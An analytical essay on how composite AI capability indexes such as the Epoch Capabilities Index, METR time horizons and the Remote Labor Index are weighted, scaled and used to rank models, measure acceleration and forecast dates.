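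Defenders of a single score can accept that a bottleneck makes the average of several success rates misleading and still expect the score to predict success at work. If one general ability drives every skill, including the weakest, a score for that ability would predict when the bottleneck will disappear.

We can see how by applying the formula from item response theory to the market report. Suppose its three skills depend on one ability, each with a discrimination of 1, and differ only in difficulty.

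| Increase in general ability | Each strong skill | Weak skill | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 40% | 77% | 36% |
| 1 | 98% | 64% | 87% | 62% |
| 2 | 99% | 83% | 94% | 82% |

The weak skill improves most because the strong ones have little room left to improve. A forecaster who knew the ability and the three difficulties could calculate the exact chance of an acceptable report.

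The recent jump on the Remote Labor Index is consistent with this. If a project had ten independent steps, an increase from 2.5% to 41.3% would require the success rate per step to rise from 69% to 92%, which a steady improvement in general ability could produce. But developers could also have caused the jump by improving one weak skill, such as checking visual work. Tracking success rates for each kind of project over time would help separate these explanations, because a general improvement should raise all the rates.

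Mertens and colleagues provide some evidence of that kind from their roughly 6,000 workplace tasks. They describe progress as a "rising tide" that lifts performance broadly and continuously, and they found little sign of "crashing waves", meaning sudden jumps in a narrow set of tasks. However, those self-contained, text-only tasks lack many of the bottlenecks that stopped agents elsewhere.

Mazeika and colleagues note that calculators replaced people who did sums but couldn't do the jobs those people took next. They argue that an AI system able to do all of today's remote work would probably have skills general enough to learn new jobs as they appeared, so Ho's shifting bottlenecks would protect workers only temporarily.

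Some bottlenecks are not skills. Wan and colleagues had a language model play workers in nearly all US occupations, break each task into steps and estimate how much time a chatbot would save. In 46.6% of occupations, the model predicted that a chatbot would save at least a quarter of the time on at least half of the tasks. When the predicted savings were small, the most common reason was physical work, but privacy rules and closed company software also ranked high. These are a model's guesses, not measurements. Still, making a chatbot more capable won't help with a hospital's billing task if the hospital won't let it see the patients' records.

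## Whether one index can measure the pace of AI progress

People use an index of AI capability to rank systems, to measure how fast they improve and to forecast when they will do something new. A ranking only needs the right order. A measure of speed also needs units that represent the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale, and a forecast needs a known link between the index and the event. An index can therefore rank systems well and still be poor for measuring speed or predicting dates.

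### How weights decide a ranking

Suppose system X scores 80 on coding and 40 on law, while system Y scores 60 and 65.

| Weights for coding and law | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 60 | 62.5 |
| 70% and 30% | 68 | 61.5 |

Y leads when the two tests count equally, and X leads once coding has more than 56% of the weight. Both rankings are valid, because a software company and a law firm need different things. If X were better at both tests, it would lead under any weights, so the choice of weights matters most when models have similar overall scores but different strengths.

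Artificial Analysis, the company whose leaderboard Zhu analysed, combines its benchmarks into an Intelligence Index. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the model scored 61 on the index, according to figures relayed by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison. Soon afterwards the company moved to version 4.3 of the index, which uses a newer edition of Terminal-Bench and adds a test of automating workflows.

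| Model | Earlier version | Version 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 53 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61 | 53 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 47 |

Astra went from five points behind Anthropic's model to level with it, and from level with OpenAI's previous model to six points ahead. A five-point swing is large for a change of this kind. If two tests in an index of ten equally weighted tests were replaced, the gap between two models would have to shift by an average of 25 points per replacement to move the overall gap by five.

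All three scores fell, probably because the new tests are harder. Comparing Astra's 53 with Sol's earlier 61 would make it look as if OpenAI had released a worse model. GPT-5.2 led version 4.0 of the index with 51, so a chart that ignored the version numbers would show almost no progress since then. The index also leaves out price. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that Astra matches Fable 5.1 at about 40% of the cost per task ($3.26 against $7.63), which may matter more to a buyer than a point or two on the index.

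In the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), each test's fitted slope acts much like a weight, although Epoch AI doesn't choose weights by hand. Epoch AI gives the example of ARC-AGI and the coding test WeirdML, which have the same difficulty (145.4) but slopes of 0.21 and 0.08. Near that difficulty, an extra index point changes the expected ARC-AGI score about 2.6 times as much as the expected WeirdML score. If the two tests are equally noisy, an ARC-AGI result counts about seven times as much (2.6²) in estimating a model's ECI score.

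The choice of benchmarks also matters. In mid-September, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* listed Astra as the top model on the ECI, with a score of 166, and noted that it led on mathematics but not on software engineering. Within a few weeks, Astra was ahead of Fable 5.1 on one index, level with it on another, and behind it on an earlier version of that second index.

### What a point is worth

A claim that progress has sped up compares two rates:

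acceleration = later gain per year / earlier gain per year

Moving the zero point or changing the size of the unit leaves this ratio unchanged. Epoch AI can therefore call absolute slopes on its index meaningless but still treat a change in slope as a sign of faster or slower progress. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

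But stretching one part of the scale more than another does change the ratio. Epoch AI notes that when the ECI launched, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. The table applies that rate to a hypothetical model family that gains ten points every year.

| Year | ECI | Time horizon | Expected ARC-AGI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 | 15 minutes | 4% |
| 2 | 140 | 1 hour | 25% |
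| 3 | 150 | 4 hours | 72% |
| 4 | 160 | 16 hours | 95% |

Progress is steady on the index. Measured in hours, each year's gain is four times the previous one. On ARC-AGI, progress speeds up in the third year and slows down in the fourth. All three columns rank the models identically, so we can't use the ranking to determine which column shows the true speed.

The same happens with real results. The best score on the Remote Labor Index, the test made from freelance projects, rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 15.8% in July 2026 and 41.3% in November. The monthly gain from July to November was more than four times the earlier gain in percentage points (6.4 against 1.5), but only 1.5 times in log-odds (0.33 against 0.22), the units behind Epoch AI's formula.

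The equal spacing of the ECI comes from the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI assumes. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, that curve treats rises from 50% to 73%, 73% to 88% and 88% to 95% as equal gains in ability. A different curve would space the models differently, and the scores alone can't establish which spacing is right. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted the scores about as well as the S-shaped curve (an R² of 0.868, against 0.864).

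This choice probably matters little overall. Replacing every ECI value with the model's rank discards the spacing, yet the ranks still correlate at about 0.97 with the original values. A larger problem is the assumption that every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape. Scores on chess puzzles, science questions and long coding tasks may rise along different curves as ability grows, and without a common shape the data determine only the order of the models.

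### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards, an acceleration of about 90%. It warns that estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain. It also reports a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons, starting in October 2024. Both accelerations roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models.

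If five ECI points always corresponded to one doubling of the time horizon, points per year and doublings per year would rise by the same percentage, and the two figures should match. The mismatch may be noise, since the two measures cover different models, but the number of ECI points per doubling may also change along the scale. If it does, the units of at least one scale change in size.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) made a more careful test, comparing eight curves on four measures. The curves ranged from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data, checked its predictions for the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated this. It also ran versions of the test that interpolated between record-setting models, because frequent releases can otherwise look like faster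 progress.

On three measures (the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon and an index of mathematics tests), the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Epoch AI has more recently put the rates at 14 ECI points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the rest. But several curves that bend upwards predicted almost as well as the two lines, so the data can't show whether progress will continue along a straight line or keep accelerating. A forecaster couldn't have drawn the two lines in early 2024, because the first reasoning models appeared that September.

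The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setup that recent training has not concentrated on. It has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could easily miss an acceleration. Epoch AI points out that the three measures that showed acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers have concentrated their training. Progress on other skills may not have sped up as much.

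Some critics think that part of the 2024 acceleration came from changes in the tests. Suppose reasoning improves by a constant 3 units a year and everything else by a constant 1. If reasoning makes up 30% of an index, the index rises by 1.6 a year (0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1). If new benchmarks raise that share to 70%, the index rises by 2.4 a year, which is 50% faster, even though every skill is still improving at the same rate.

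Epoch AI doesn't reweight its index in this way. But the hardest benchmarks largely determine where the strongest models stand, and many of the benchmarks created since 2024 test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, so the top of the scale may measure reasoning more than the bottom does. METR's tasks could have a similar flaw, because the shortest quarter are mostly single software actions and the rest are mostly whole projects. If success on the projects depends more sharply on ability, steady progress would appear to speed up as models moved from single actions to projects. The shared flaw would then explain why the ECI and the time horizon agree about 2024.

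The evidence for this explanation is suggestive at best. Benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, as it predicts. But older benchmarks may look flat because most of the models tested on them score near the maximum, and the fit may be correcting properly for the difference in slope. A good check would be to score each model only on benchmarks that predate its release. If the acceleration remained, changes in the tests would be a much weaker explanation.

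Benchmark designers choose their tasks with current models in mind. On Epoch AI's podcast, Burnham recommends trying some of the harder questions on models early and moving to another project if the models can already answer them. This is a sensible use of a research budget, but it means that the tests used in the index depend on the models the index is supposed to measure.

### Whether capability has a good y-axis

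Some critics go further and argue that AI capability has "no good y-axis", meaning no vertical scale on which equal distances stand for equal amounts of progress. Their argument concerns two inferences that every chart of progress depends on. The first is from a test score to the ability the test measures, such as answering mathematics questions. The second is from that ability to what people care about, such as being good at mathematics.

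A ranking can remain correct through both steps even if each link is only approximate, because a system that scores higher is still probably better. Measuring how much better it is requires both links to be almost exact. For example, a person who knows twice as many words probably speaks a language better, but nobody would call them twice as good at it. Similarly, we can say that one model is more capable than another even when we can't say by how much.

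Time horizons seem to avoid this problem because hours have a true zero and equal units, but equal gains in hours may not be equal gains in capability. METR estimated time horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. If hours measured capability directly, that 426-minute gain would be a bigger advance than all of AI's progress up to Opus 4.5. A slightly harder problem can take a person several times as long, so exponential growth in task length could reflect steady growth in skill.

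Defenders of an index can reply that its units have meaning because it predicts results. Epoch AI publishes a chart that gives the expected score on each benchmark for any ECI value. With the slopes given earlier, an extra ten points multiplies the odds of success by about 8 on ARC-AGI and by about 2.2 on WeirdML, whatever the model's starting ECI. If those ratios hold for models that Epoch AI did not use in the fit, a point on the index has a definite meaning, even though nobody can observe general ability directly. Physicists once had the same difficulty with temperature. Mercury and alcohol thermometers disagreed between their fixed points, and physicists developed a trustworthy scale only after long work on both instruments and theory.

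The reply is only partly right, because good predictions can make an index useful without showing that its spacing is the true one. If someone squared every ECI value and adjusted the formulas to match, the new index would predict every score just as well, but progress that looked steady on the old index would seem to accelerate.

Measures of real-world outcomes make the spacing of scores less important. A forecaster can ask whether AI completed more freelance projects or earned more for its developers without choosing a scale, which is necessary when asking whether "capability" accelerated. Some critics therefore prefer economic measures, since a doubling of unemployment would matter to people in a way that an ECI of 300 might not. But revenue and employment also depend on prices, regulation and how quickly firms reorganise, so they can lag years behind what the systems can do.

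### Different speeds in 2026

On the public ECI, the pace of progress in 2026 looks similar to that of the previous two years. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored 154. Astra scored 166 about ten months later, a rate of roughly 15 points a year, which is close to the 14 that Epoch AI gives for the period since September 2024. But the 90% interval for Gemini 3 Pro runs from 151.5 to 158.4. That uncertainty alone allows any rate from about 9 to 18 points a year, so a moderate speed-up or slowdown in 2026 could easily go unnoticed.

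In November 2026, however, METR estimated that progress inside Anthropic had about doubled, according to a summary by Globaia. METR relied partly on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR's estimate was higher than Anthropic's published figure, mainly because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. METR said that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

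Both results can be right. The public index tracks the best released model from any developer, so it can't show faster progress in models that a company hasn't released. One developer can also speed up even if the frontier as a whole does not.

METR's time horizon provides little evidence about the pace of AI progress in 2026. Globaia gives a horizon of about 17 hours for April, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours less reliable. Evidence from work inside AI companies is also inconclusive. OpenAI reported rising success rates, while Naam inferred short time horizons for real research. These findings are compatible, because performance can be low and still improve quickly, but neither shows whether progress in real research is speeding up.

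### ADeLe scores over time

Changes in the tests should affect the ADeLe scales less, because written guides set their levels. One analysis plotted the scores of 21 language models by release date. It merged the 18 scales into ten groups and, for each group, drew a straight line through the models that had matched or beaten every earlier score.

Scores rose in all ten groups, and the lines fitted well in every group except attention. The researchers saw no clear change in the rate of improvement. On the volume scale, each level above the lowest ones represents about ten times as much human working time as the level before, so a straight line there means exponential growth in the length of tasks. That agrees with METR's trend, though it comes from different tests.

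The analysis also compared language models with school pupils in seven of the ten groups, using 183 questions from TIMSS, an international test for 13- and 14-year-olds. The reference point was an imaginary pupil, meant to represent roughly the top fifth, who correctly answers every question that at least 20% of pupils get right and fails the rest. Language models passed this level in all seven groups in 2023 and 2024.

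This is evidence against any skill staying weak while the average rises, at least for written questions. A forecaster couldn't have ruled that out from the average alone. But the profiles are weak evidence about the speed of progress. The trend in every group has now passed level 5, where ADeLe scores become partly guesswork. The analysis also included no Claude models and no tasks that require tools or images, and its straight-line fit can't show whether progress sped up or slowed down.

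ADeLe also has a problem with units. Its knowledge levels go from secondary school (3) to undergraduate study (4) and postgraduate study (5). These descriptions are much more informative than "150 points", but nobody has shown that the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. If it isn't, a straight line on the chart doesn't mean steady progress in knowledge.

### From an index value to a date

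The forecast time for the index to reach a given value is the number of points remaining divided by the number gained per year. At 14 points a year, a frontier at 166 in September 2026 would reach 180 a year later. At 9 points a year it would take about 19 months, and at 18 points about nine months.

Traders on Manifold, a play-money betting website, already bet on such forecasts in *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* In one snapshot, the prices implied a 73% chance that the top score would be 170 or higher, and the 14-point trend from September leads to about 170 at the end of the year. If Epoch AI changes its method, the rules use its latest official scores, and if the scores change their meaning, the person who settles the bet may adjust them. The first rule became relevant in November, when the ECI moved to a new statistical method, as Epoch AI's *Our latest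 work* records.

Most forecasters care about an event in the world, though, and use the index only to help predict it. The index can date an event more precisely when success rises sharply with ability. On ARC-AGI, a model needs about 13 more points to raise its expected score from 20% to 80%, which takes 11 months at the recent rate. On WeirdML, the same rise requires about 35 points, or two and a half years. Even a perfect forecast of the index would therefore leave a wide range of plausible dates for a task like WeirdML.

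Nobody has established this link for paid work. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on its staff's real tasks, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on its index. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee. The result doesn't show how many more points a model would need, or whether a higher index value would be enough.

Separate indexes for each subject could remove one source of forecasting error. In Epoch AI's example, a model is five index points better at mathematics than in general, a gap equal to about four months of progress. If that gap persisted, a forecast based on the general index would predict mathematical results about four months too late. But a mathematics index uses fewer benchmarks, so its trend is noisier, and over a year or two an error in the trend could easily make the forecast wrong by more than four months.

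Nobody seems to have tested which approach predicts dates more accurately. The tests by Ruan and colleagues, by Zhu and for the four-axis index all measured how well scores could be predicted, not when models would reach them. Most of the dates the four-axis index gives for AI overtaking people are still in the future.

Epoch AI's comparison of the eight curves used one measure at a time, but its design would also work for comparing a general index with several narrower ones. Researchers could discard all results after some past date, forecast each benchmark's next six months once from the general index and once from the narrower ones, and compare the errors. They could also compare the date each method predicted for models to pass 50% on a benchmark with the actual date. Much of the data for such a test is already public.
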